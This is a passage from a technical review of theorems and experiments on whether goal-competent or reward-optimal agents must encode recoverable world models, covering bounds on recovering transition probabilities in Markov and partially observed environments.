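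The simplest goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and one of three time conditions: now, next (at the following step) or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these sub-goals. A goal may also have alternatives, and achieving any one of them is enough. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

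Performance is the probability of achieving the goal. A policy has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible policy).

With δ = 0.2, for example, the policy must achieve each goal at least 80 per cent as often as the best policy could. Richens and colleagues assume only this competence, not that the policy has consistent preferences or maximises anything.

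Having many goals makes even easy environments demanding. The wall-follower was a counterexample to the conjecture in loop-free mazes because its only task was to reach the exit. Here it would also have to reach any chosen cell and leave it in any chosen direction. A constant policy fails even on one-step goals, because one goal can require action a now and another action b.

### How the first action reveals a probability

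The proof uses a particular kind of either-or goal. Suppose a robot stands in front of a stiff door that opens with probability p when pushed and later swings shut again. The goal offers two alternatives:

- Turn left first, and then get the door open at most k times in m pushes.
- Turn right first, and then get the door open more than k times in m pushes.

The first action only records which alternative the robot is attempting. In either case, the robot then returns to the door and pushes it, m times in all. It can always return because the environment is communicating, but it cannot influence how often the door opens. The best chance of success with each alternative is therefore a binomial probability that depends only on p, m and k.

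For p = 0.3 and m = 10, the table shows the two chances of success for several values of k and the first actions a policy can take without exceeding its failure rate.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | First action if δ = 0 | First action if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left | either |
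| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left | left |

An observer increases k from zero and notes the first value at which the robot turns left. A perfect policy switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. A policy with δ = 0.5 can switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. In a Markov process, the transition function is enough to predict what would happen under any policy, including those the agent never follows.

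The observer needs to see only the robot's first action and doesn't have to watch it push the door. The switch comes at a high k if the door opens more often than not, and at a low k if it seldom opens. A perfect policy switches at the median number of openings. Imperfect policies may switch anywhere within a range around the median, and most of the proof is about the width of that range.

### How accurate the recovered model is

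Each push takes up two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing and one for the result. With the first action, m attempts make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. The main theorem, Theorem 1, gives the error of the estimate p̂ as

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect policy, the bound is 0.1 at n = 51, or 25 attempts. Reducing it to 0.01 takes n = 5,001, or 2,500 attempts, and each further tenfold reduction also requires goals about a hundred times as deep.

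The formula overstates the possible error for perfect policies because it has to cover every value of δ. The median of a binomial distribution is within 1 of its mean, so when δ = 0 the error is at most 1/m, or 0.04 for 25 attempts and 0.0004 for 2,500. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper estimate, with one term that scales as δ/√n and another as 1/n.

The theorem holds even for policies that usually fail. With δ = 0.99, a policy may achieve each goal only one per cent as often as the best policy, yet the bound for p = 0.5 at n = 5,001 is still 0.1. This is because a deterministic policy has to choose one alternative, and a bad choice in a long series almost never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, the chance of more than 1,500 successes in 2,500 attempts is less than one in 10^20, so a policy that chose this alternative would not reach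 even one per cent of the best success rate.

Rare transitions are harder to recover. If p = 0.001, the error bound at n = 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. A policy can therefore do well on all goals of this depth without containing useful information about such rare events. This matters if the rare event is a disaster. If the disaster is permanent, the environment is no longer communicating, so the theorem does not apply.

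The theorem assumes competence on every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only a small family of either-or goals for each transition. A policy could fail at every other goal and still reveal the transition probabilities. This makes the result stronger as a statement about information, and the proof makes little use of the general ability in the paper's title.

### Agents with only immediate goals

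Richens and colleagues then ask whether an agent must plan several steps ahead for its choices to reveal anything about its environment. Their second theorem concerns myopic agents, which have to reach one of a set of target states at the next step. Even if a myopic agent is optimal for all such goals, its choices don't bound any individual transition probability.

The proof uses an environment where the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the action, so every policy is optimal for immediate goals. Whatever the agent does, an observer therefore cannot rule out that it is in such an environment, and the probability of a given transition could be anything from 0 to 1.

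An optimal myopic policy can still reveal how actions compare. If it pushes the door to open it, and could have pulled, then pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling. But the observer cannot tell whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. Similarly, the copying policy in the corridor example can always take the right action without containing a numerical estimate of anything.

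Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for agents that pursue several sub-goals over several steps. But the form of the goals matters as much as the number of steps. Immediate goals joined by "or" merge into one broader goal, so "next, the door is open, or next, the door is shut" is satisfied whatever happens. A goal of depth three can instead have the robot turn left or right, then push the door once, and succeed only if the result matches its turn. The robot's first action then shows whether p is above or below one half. This goal requires hardly any more planning than an immediate one, but the policy has to predict the result before the push.

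### The experiment

Real agents may be excellent at some goals and hopeless at others, in which case δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether their method still works when the failure rate is low only on average. Theorems about partially observed environments also use this weaker condition.

The experiment used a randomly generated process with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Agents were trained on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten retrainings at each length. The probabilities were recovered using simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

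Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues measured this depth as the greatest n at which the average failure rate was at most 0.04, and found that the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√n. With the depth setting fixed at 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell even though worst-case regret was total, meaning that every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals.

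An agent can fail totally on a few goals even when its estimates are only slightly wrong, because long runs magnify small errors. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.45, an agent estimates it as 0.55, and the goal offers a choice between 50 successes in a row and 50 failures in a row. The agent chooses the successes, which are only (0.45/0.55)^50, or about 0.00004, times as likely as the failures. Its failure rate on this goal is almost 1, although its estimate is off by only 0.1.

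A more serious limitation is that the agents in the experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and planned with those estimates. The recovery method had no access to the estimates, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices alone. But it cannot show whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one, which is the more interesting question for the agent-structure problem. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question by decoding models from the value estimates of agents trained on several rewards.

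Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the recovery method. In 10,000 random steps, each of the 100 combinations of state and action occurs 100 times on average. If an outcome has probability 0.2, its frequency in 100 trials typically differs from 0.2 by about 0.03. The average error for these agents levelled off at a similar value, 0.031, as the goals got deeper.

### Random policies

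*General agents contain world models* assumes that the policy is deterministic and observes the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

A random policy may turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, so the observer has to compare the probabilities of the two first actions. If δ is below one half, the policy must favour the better alternative whenever the difference between them is large enough. The observer finds the value of k where the preference changes and divides it by m, as before. With m attempts, the error is at most

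√( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.18 for 25 attempts and 0.012 for 2,500. If δ rises to 0.4, the bound for 2,500 attempts is 0.020. The error still approaches zero as the goals get deeper, but the bound is somewhat weaker than for deterministic policies.

The limit of one half is necessary for goals of this kind. A policy that tosses a coin to decide its first action attempts the better alternative half the time, so it always achieves at least half of the best success rate, even though its choices contain no information about p. A deterministic policy cannot randomize like this, which is why the original theorem allows any δ below 1. Cifuentes attributes the limit to using goals with two alternatives, so other goals might avoid it.

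### Hidden states and the lack of a time limit

In partially observed environments, the policy receives an observation that may not identify the state. The error bound for random policies still holds, even when every state produces the same observation and the observations therefore give no information about the state.

This happens because the goals still refer to the true states. Since the environment is finite and communicating, a policy that acts at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there. It can therefore complete the m attempts without detecting that it has done so. Its chance of success is the same binomial probability as before, and only the first action requires knowledge of p.

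Random actions can even be necessary. Cifuentes describes an environment in which the policy must take action a in one state and action b in the next, but the two states look identical. A deterministic policy that responds only to the current observation takes the same action in both states, so it never gets past both, while a random one eventually does.

If the goals refer to observations instead, the theorem fails. When all states look the same, a goal about observations is either trivial or impossible, so a policy can be optimal without containing any information about the transitions. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions can be recovered in less extreme cases. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav obtain a positive result by assuming that the environment can be reset. The observer can then recreate the same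 history repeatedly and question the agent at that point. This recovers a model of how observations follow one another, which is more natural for an agent to learn than the probabilities of states it cannot distinguish.

Both the original theorem and the extension to hidden states allow unlimited time. Suppose a lock has a code of 20 binary digits and resets after any wrong digit. A policy that presses the two buttons at random needs about two million presses on average to open it, but is optimal if the goal is to open the lock eventually.

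Cifuentes warns that a time penalty might make his result for partially observed environments false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. A penalty also complicates the either-or goals. If the robot has a long walk back to the door every time it gets through, successful pushes take longer than unsuccessful ones. A policy might then choose the alternative with fewer openings because it is quicker, so its first action would depend on both probabilities and travel times. An observer might be able to separate the two, but the existing proof does not show how. This gap is significant because real tasks nearly always have deadlines or costs.

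### Simpler goals and local guarantees

Either-or goals are easy to describe in words, but the formal language has no notation for counting, so each goal must be written as a list of every order in which the successes and failures could occur. With 25 attempts, a goal contains 2^25, or 33,554,432, alternatives. Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives the width of a goal and shows that goals of width 2 are enough.

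In his goals, the policy chooses between r successes in a row, which have probability p^r, and s failures in a row, which have probability (1 − p)^s. For the stiff door, with p = 0.3, the probability is 0.028 for ten failures, 0.09 for two successes and 0.027 for three. A perfect policy therefore chooses two successes over ten failures, but ten failures over three successes. These two choices imply that p is between about 0.245 and 0.302. For deterministic policies with δ below one half, the error is of order log n / n, which shrinks faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

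The policy also needs to be competent at far fewer goals. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, while the number of goals of width 2 grows only exponentially, and the proof uses a number of goals proportional to n. However, long runs of successes are rare. If p = 0.5, even the best policy gets 25 successes in a row only about once in 34 million tries, whereas in the original either-or goals, one of the alternatives always has at least an even chance. So although the simpler goals are easier to write down, it would be much harder to check by experiment that a policy is good at them.

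In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to assuming the same failure rate for every goal, because small weaknesses accumulate when a goal requires repeating a task. A policy with 99 per cent of the best success rate on a task has less than half the best success rate on a goal that requires 69 repetitions, if it treats each repetition the same way. They use this argument to show that no imperfect policy without memory can keep the same failure rate at every depth. A simpler argument is enough for deterministic policies without memory. A goal of depth two can require action a in some state and later action b in the same state, but such a policy always takes the same action there.

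They therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on goals that test that transition. Their goals compare exactly r successes in m attempts with exactly r + 1, and the error is at most

1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For a perfect policy, p = 0.5 and 25 attempts, the newer bound is about 0.019, compared with 0.1 from the older bound of Richens and colleagues. But the newer bound's second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. With δ = 0.1 and 2,500 attempts, the newer bound is 0.031 and the older one is 0.011. The newer bound is better when the policy is nearly perfect and the goals are of moderate depth.

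Lu and colleagues also tested their method in a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, the agent collected the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had not passed, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, estimated a model and searched for the shortest path in it, so the test distinguished good parts of an explicit model from bad ones.

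Their procedure requires the tester to know the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance. The original theorem has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its recovery algorithm does not use the true probabilities, but confirming that a policy is within δ of the best requires knowing how well the best policy would do, which depends on p. A tester who can run the environment could also estimate p directly by pushing the door 2,500 times and counting the outcomes. The theorem is useful mainly when there is independent reason to trust the agent's competence, such as a long record of success in a domain that people understand less well than the agent does.

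Without that trust, the recovered model may be wrong. Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy does well on them. If a robot wrongly turns right, we can't tell from its choices alone whether it has a poor estimate of the door or has a good estimate and plans badly.

### Recoverable information and working parts

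Unlike the integral controller, a policy that satisfies the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues contains information about how its environment responds to actions, so the theorem is an advance on the results about regulators. This leaves open what it means for a policy to "contain" such information.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between the world model and the planner that queries it. On this view, which is close to Wentworth's, a world model is a component that one could replace or connect to a different planner.

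A table indexed by goals shows how much the two meanings differ. A process with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For goals with 25 attempts, each combination has 25 relevant values of k, from 0 to 24. A table with 50,000 entries can therefore store the correct first action for every either-or goal in the proof. Another 400 entries can store the action to take in each state to reach each target state. This policy performs perfectly on these goals, and an observer can recover the transition probabilities from it. But it never predicts an outcome or compares two plans, because whoever filled in the table did that in advance.

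A finite table can be optimal for every goal up to any fixed depth, not just the goals in the proof. There are finitely many different goals up to that depth, and the right action depends only on the goal, the current state and the progress made so far. The table would be astronomically large, but the theorem does not limit its size.

Suppose we add Altair's cap on description length. The 50,000 entries are very repetitive, because for each combination the first action is "right" up to some value of k and "left" from then on. We therefore only need to store the point where the action changes. Each combination has 26 possible points, so storing one takes about 4.7 bits, and the full list takes about 9,400 bits. A cap of 20,000 bits would exclude the plain table but leave room for this list and a simple rule for reading it. The list is a set of rounded transition probabilities, and it occupies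 an identifiable part of the program. So a cap on length could favour a separate world model, at least in this example. It would still not favour a planner, since the policy only has to compare k with a stored number.

Limiting program length is more promising when the policy must handle the full range of goals. A short program cannot store a separate answer for each goal, but it could store the 2,000 probabilities and calculate a plan for whichever goal it receives. Jonsson and Bäckström's two universal plans differ in the same way, since one is a huge table and the other is a small but slow planner. But nobody in this line of work has proved that every short policy that succeeds on all the goals must plan. Richens and colleagues do not attempt to prove this, since they impose no limit on length or running time.

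*General agents contain world models* proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the policy uses the model for planning or any other particular purpose. Richens, Everitt and Abel state this limit explicitly, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. The conference proceedings version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" is the better word, because "need" suggests that the agent relies on the model when it acts.

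One conclusion that Richens and colleagues draw doesn't depend on how the policy works inside. If an agent that succeeds at deep goals always determines an accurate model, then training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. Where nobody can learn accurate transition probabilities, no training method can guarantee good performance on deep goals of this kind. They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This is right in the sense that any training method must acquire the information in the model, but the trained system doesn't have to consult a model while it runs, as the table shows.

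Finding out whether a model is a working part of a system requires looking inside the system or changing something there. Changing one entry in the table alters the response to one goal, while changing one number in the shorter list can alter the responses to many goals about the same transition. In a planner, changing one number can also change the route to a distant state. Researchers who study neural networks find internal activity that seems to represent the state of the world, alter it, and check whether the network's actions change to match.

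Richens and colleagues worry that this method is circular, because expecting the agent to respond sensibly to such changes assumes that it already has a causal world model (an earlier theorem derives causal models from successful adaptation to changed environments). The worry is justified if the researcher assumes the responses will be sensible, but less so if the researcher makes the change and measures what happens, since a lookup table could fail the test. The method Richens and colleagues use avoids the issue by relying only on the policy's choices, so it cannot distinguish the table from the planner.

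The setting provides even less information about the third supposed part of an agent, a representation of values. The policy always receives a fully specified goal as input, so the theorem, like those about regulators, cannot show that a successful policy must have goals of its own.

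## Finite Markov environments with rewards

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually score a policy by its rewards instead of by how often it achieves a goal. They take the same kind of finite controlled Markov process, attach a numerical reward r to each step, and add up the rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected discounted total from there on, and an optimal policy gives every state the highest value possible. Whether such a policy reveals anything about its environment depends on which variables r can be a function of.

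A small example illustrates most of the results. A factory machine is either stopped or running, and each hour its owner leaves it alone or services it. A stopped machine will be running an hour later with probability 0.1 if the owner leaves it and 0.5 if he services it. For a running machine, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. The discount factor is 0.9.

### When "optimal for some reward" has content

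If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal. Saying that a policy is optimal for some reward therefore tells us nothing about the policy or its structure. This problem is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant, because any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward.

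Excluding constant rewards does not help if the reward can depend on the action, because any policy is optimal for a reward that is 1 when an action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. Being optimal for some non-constant reward therefore does not distinguish a planner from a lookup table filled in at random.

One remedy is to delay the reward until after the choices. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* considers deterministic environments where only the state at a final time has value. Suppose every state can be reached from every other in one step, and a policy always stays in its current state. If some states were worth more than others, the policy could do better by moving to one of them. It is therefore optimal only in the trivial case where all states have the same value. The argument fails if rewards at earlier times can be chosen freely.

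Another remedy is to require a simple reward. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* proposes comparing two ways of drawing a policy at random, either directly or by first drawing a reward and then a policy that is optimal for it. A policy is coherent to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it than the first. To give simple rewards more weight, one can draw rewards that are zero on most transitions. In small deterministic environments, how often a policy stayed in the same state was the best single predictor of how it had been drawn.

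A common compromise is to let rewards depend only on the state, which rules out half of the owner's deterministic policies unless the reward is constant. Servicing makes the machine more likely to run in either state, so the owner should always service it if running has a higher reward than being stopped, and never if it has a lower one. The other two policies, which service the machine in only one of the states, are optimal only for a constant reward. But a sensible owner would follow one of them, servicing the machine only when it has stopped, if servicing cost money. The restriction therefore gives the phrase content by excluding an ordinary goal. It also doesn't establish any structure, since each of the two remaining policies takes the same action in both states.

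### Two environments that no state-action reward can tell apart

In the results on recovering a world model, the observer instead chooses the reward, knows which actions are optimal for it, and tries to work out the transition probabilities. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) assumes the most favourable case, in which the observer knows all the optimal actions in every state for every reward of a given form. The observer cannot distinguish two environments with the same states, actions and discount factor if their optimal actions are the same in every state for every such reward.

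For rewards r(s, a) on the state and action, Batra proves that this is not enough to recover the probabilities. Let P_{s,a} be the row of next-state probabilities for action a in state s, and Q_{s,a} the same row in a second environment. The two environments look alike exactly when there is an invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to 1, such that for every state and action

Q_{s,a} = ( P_{s,a} + (1/γ)(L − I)_s ) L⁻¹,

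where I is the identity matrix and (L − I)_s is row s of L − I. Here are two environments that look like the machine's, with the probability that the machine will be running an hour later.

| State and action | Original | Shifted | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, leave | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Stopped, service | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| Running, leave | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.856 |
| Running, service | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.956 |

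The shifted environment adds 0.1 to every entry, so the rows of its L are (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.9, 1.9). The machine runs more often, but the increase is the same whatever the owner does, so his choices stay the same. In the halved environment, where the rows of L are (1, 0) and (−1, 2), servicing has half its original effect. The machine also tends to stay in its present state for longer, so each success is worth twice as much, and the two changes cancel.

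Suppose a running machine earns 10 an hour and a service costs 3. In the original environment, a running machine is worth 14.3 more than a stopped one. Servicing a stopped machine raises its chance of running by 0.4, which is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 14.3, or about 5.14, for a net gain of 2.14. Servicing a running machine loses 0.43. In the halved environment, the difference in value is 28.6 and servicing a stopped machine raises its chance of running by 0.2, so the gain and loss are the same as in the original. But if the machine is serviced only when stopped, it runs about 56 per cent of the time in the original environment, 67 per cent in the shifted one and 63 per cent in the halved one.

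A result of Batra's explains why the gains agree as well as the choices. Two environments look alike exactly when, for every reward and every deterministic policy, taking any action once and then following the policy has the same advantage in both environments over following the policy from the start. The observer can measure this advantage by raising the reward for an inferior action until it becomes optimal. In the example, the reward for servicing a running machine would have to rise by 0.43.

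The proof of the formula uses rewards that make the agent indifferent:

1. Choose any value v(s) for each state, and set r(s, a) = v(s) − γP_{s,a}v. In the original environment, this reward exactly cancels the differences between the actions' prospects, so every action is optimal and the states have the values v.
2. If the second environment looks alike, every action must be optimal there too. All policies then give the states the same values, w.
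3. Writing out those values for one policy shows that w = Lv for some matrix L. Since all policies share the same w, they share the same L, and comparing them row by row gives the formula.

Indifference is only a convenience here. Batra shows that rewards with a single optimal action in each state lead to the same classification.

Near any environment whose probabilities are all positive, the look-alikes form a family with n(n − 1) free parameters, where n is the number of states. An environment with m actions in every state has mn(n − 1) free parameters. For the machine, the family has two and the environment has four, and shifting and rescaling account for the family's two. For a process with 20 states and 5 actions, the counts are 380 and 1,900. An observer who also knew the owner's choices at another discount factor could rule out the halved environment but not the shifted one.

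The ambiguity matters even for a system with a separate model and planner. If the owner planned with the halved probabilities, he would be wrong about all four transitions but still choose optimally for every state-action reward.

### Rewards on the next state, and rewards on states alone

A reward r(s, a, s′) may also depend on the next state, which lets the observer offer bets. For example, he could pay the owner 9 if a stopped machine that the owner leaves alone is running an hour later, charge him 1 if it isn't, and set every other reward to zero. In the original environment this bet is fair, since 9 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0, and both actions are optimal. The owner should leave the machine alone in the shifted environment, where the bet is worth 1, and service it in the halved one, where it is worth −0.5.

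Batra's theorem for these rewards has three conditions. Two environments look alike exactly when:

- they look alike for state-action rewards;
- their rows agree in every state with at least two actions;
- wherever their rows differ in a state with only one action, a reward for visiting that state would leave every action optimal everywhere.

If every state offers a choice, the observer therefore recovers all the probabilities. If only some do, he still recovers them for almost every environment whose probabilities are all positive. In Batra's exception, one state has a single action and the other has two actions with identical effects. Since neither state offers a real choice, changing what happens after the single action cannot affect what the agent chooses.

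The bets pay off after one step, so an agent that cares only about the next reward reveals as much as one that plans far ahead. Recovery here depends on the observer being free to set the odds of each bet. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' result that optimal behaviour on immediate goals does not bound any individual probability, because their immediate goals are all worth the same.

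With rewards on states alone, the observer learns much less. Batra proves that two environments look alike exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of state rewards in both. Each set is defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so one can check the condition, but Batra has no explicit formula for all the look-alikes. In the machine's case, the observer learns only that servicing helps in both states. Batra's two-state example compares an environment in which the better action adds 0.4 and 0.2 to the chance of reaching the preferred state with one in which it adds 0.1 and 0.3. The observer cannot tell them apart using state rewards. This is possible with state-action rewards, because two-state environments then look alike only if all their effects differ by one common factor.

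The environment, the class of policies and the standard of optimality are the same in all three cases. Whether the observer recovers every probability, a family of candidates, or little more than the direction of an effect depends only on the form of the reward. The description "optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes" is therefore incomplete. The reward can also be chosen to favor or prevent recovery. Rewarding bets on the next state comes close to asking the agent for its probabilities, so a theorem based on such bets assumes much of its conclusion. State rewards make full recovery impossible even in an environment as simple as the machine.

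The choice of reward type also involves a tradeoff between finding two supposed parts of an agent, its values and its world model. If rewards depend only on states, it is informative to say that a policy is optimal for some reward, as one would want when looking for a representation of values. Richer rewards recover more of the world model than state-only rewards, but they also make every policy optimal for some reward.

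All of Batra's theorems assume exactly optimal actions for infinitely many rewards. How much can be learned from finitely many rewards, or from a nearly optimal agent, is an open problem.

### One policy and one reward

Most real policies pursue a single objective. Dovetail, when it advertised its 2025 fellowship, suggested looking for a more plausible set of goals than the one Richens and colleagues use. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, reduce the set to one known reward on states, which must not be constant. They ask how many bits of information about the environment an observer gains on learning which policy is optimal. The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities, and the policies are deterministic and have no memory. With n states and m actions, the answer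 is exactly

n log₂ m.

The proof divides the space of environments by optimal policy. Swapping the transition probabilities of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Each of the m^n policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the space. Ties take up no volume, because the difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function, which is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, since any two policies differ in value in some environment. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the space to 1/m^n of its former size. The result also holds for average reward over time, and for total reward over a fixed number of steps, apart from a minor exception for a single step.

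With 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy carries about 46 bits of information about 1,900 free probabilities. This is the most it could carry, since 46 bits are enough to write down any policy of this kind. For the machine, the optimal policy carries two bits. If running has the higher reward, the policy shows which action is more likely to lead to running in each of the two states.

The measure is limited because it gives every policy the same score, here two bits, even a constant policy such as "always service". The number of bits also depends partly on what the observer already knows. The uniform distribution treats actions as interchangeable (the theorem extends to any other distribution that does), but an engineer who already knew that servicing helps would learn nothing from seeing the owner do it. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how a policy stores the information,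 and they leave nearly optimal policies to future work.

### Rewards for completing a sequence

A reward can also depend on a whole history. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a sequence of up to n actions, outcomes and goals. An agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, without discounting. These tasks are similar to the sequential goals from which Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities, but the paper's conclusion covers only afforded actions. An action is afforded in a state if its result there is close to the intended one. For example, picking up a block is afforded when the robot's gripper is beside it, but not when the gripper is across the room.

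The theorem assumes a communicating environment, a state with at least two afforded actions, and a deterministic agent. The agent's chance of success may fall more than ζ short of the best possible on a random task with probability at most δ. An observer can then recover the transition probabilities of the afforded actions, and for any ε > 0 the chance that the error reaches φ + ε is at most

ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), with φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( δ(1 − δ) ).

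With n = 50, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the probability that the error reaches 0.18 is below 3 per cent. An agent may fail badly at a few tasks, which the original theorem did not allow. In exchange, Khetarpal and colleagues assume that failure on one task is independent of failure on the others. This assumption is doubtful, because an agent with a poor estimate of one transition will tend to fail at all the tasks that depend on it.

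Their experiments address a different question. They show that a robot using a language model as an explicit world model searches more efficiently when it considers only afforded actions. In a task with three blocks, the restricted search finished in five steps on average, while the unrestricted search never finished within its ten-step limit.

### Reading the model from numerical values

Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate Q-values as well as choosing actions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted total from taking the action and then following the agent's policy. Letcher and colleagues assume that the observer can read these numbers, along with the policy and the rewards. If the agent earns r(s′) on arriving in state s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state, the Bellman equation says that

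Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′) + γV(s′) ], summed over the next states s′.

An agent normally solves this equation for Q, but here the observer knows everything except P and solves for P. Suppose the owner always services the machine and earns 1 whenever it is running the next hour. The bracketed term is 6.164 if the machine is stopped the next hour and 7.534 if it is running. The Q-value of leaving a stopped machine is 6.301, a tenth of the way from the first value to the second, so a stopped machine left alone has a 0.1 probability of running the next hour. The observer can work out this probability from one Q-value, but could not from the optimal actions for every state reward.

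With more than two states, one Q-value may not determine the transition probabilities. For example, if three states have brackets of 0, 1 and 2, a Q-value of 1 could mean that the agent is certain to reach the middle state or that it has an equal chance of reaching each of the other two. Each further reward adds an equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that n rewards determine all the transition probabilities in an environment with n states, for any policy and almost every choice of rewards. In deterministic environments, one reward is almost always enough. A maze with a reward only at the exit is an exception, because cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value, but adding a little random noise to the rewards separates them. In random environments, for every n ≥ 4, there are cases that remain ambiguous even if the observer knows the Q-values of every policy at every discount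 factor for one reward.

In practice, the method seems to need fewer rewards than the theorems require. In one experiment, agents learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. Their Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, a task the agents had never practised. In another environment, one agent was trained on positions and another on velocities. The models recovered from these two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment.

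Unlike the agents that Richens and colleagues tested, these agents had no explicit model. But the theorems assume accurate Q-values rather than successful behaviour, so they hold however bad the policy is. If an owner never services his machine and correctly predicts his poor returns, his Q-values reveal the same four probabilities as those of an owner who runs it perfectly. Because the method relies on Q-values inside the agent, it cannot be applied to a system that computes none.

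## Partially observed environments scored on average

The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a policy to observe the whole state of its environment and to be competent at every goal up to some depth. They left open what a policy would have to learn about variables it cannot observe. Cifuentes extended the theorem to hidden states, but the extension keeps the competence requirement and relies on goals that refer to the hidden states.

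*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes both conditions. The policy receives observations and needs low regret only on average, but every goal must be a bet about what the policy will observe next.

### Tests and bets

Let h be the history so far, meaning the observations received and the actions taken. A test T consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event, such as a particular observation at the end. Its success probability p is the chance that the event occurs if those actions follow h. Its margin is

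m = |p − ½|,

which measures how far the test is from a coin toss.

Suppose a cook stands in front of a closed freezer. The test is to open the door and see solid ice. After an ordinary night the ice is solid with probability 0.9, and after a power cut with probability 0.2, so the margins are 0.4 and 0.3. The cook's current observation is a closed door in both cases. A longer test might be to wait an hour before opening the door.

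Each test defines a betting goal. The policy reports L to bet that the event will occur, or R to bet that it won't. This bet is the policy's only choice, and it doesn't affect what happens next. The environment then carries out the action sequence, and the policy succeeds if its bet was right.

Regret on a bet is the shortfall from the best possible chance of winning, as a fraction of that best chance. Let w be the probability that the policy makes the worse bet. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, so the policy wins with probability

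(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best policy wins with probability ½ + m. The shortfall is 2mw, and dividing it by ½ + m gives the identity behind most of the results:

regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the cook tosses a coin after an ordinary night, w is 0.5 and m is 0.4, so the regret is about 0.44. This is right, since he wins half the time but could have won nine times in ten.

### What low average regret rules out

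The factor 4m/(1 + 2m) rises with the margin, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a certain outcome. At a margin of 0.25 it is ⅔. So if every test has a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 0.05, the average probability of a wrong bet is at most 0.05 ÷ ⅔, or 0.075. Nayebi's first result for partially observed environments is that a bettor with low average regret must tell likely events from unlikely ones wherever the difference is large.

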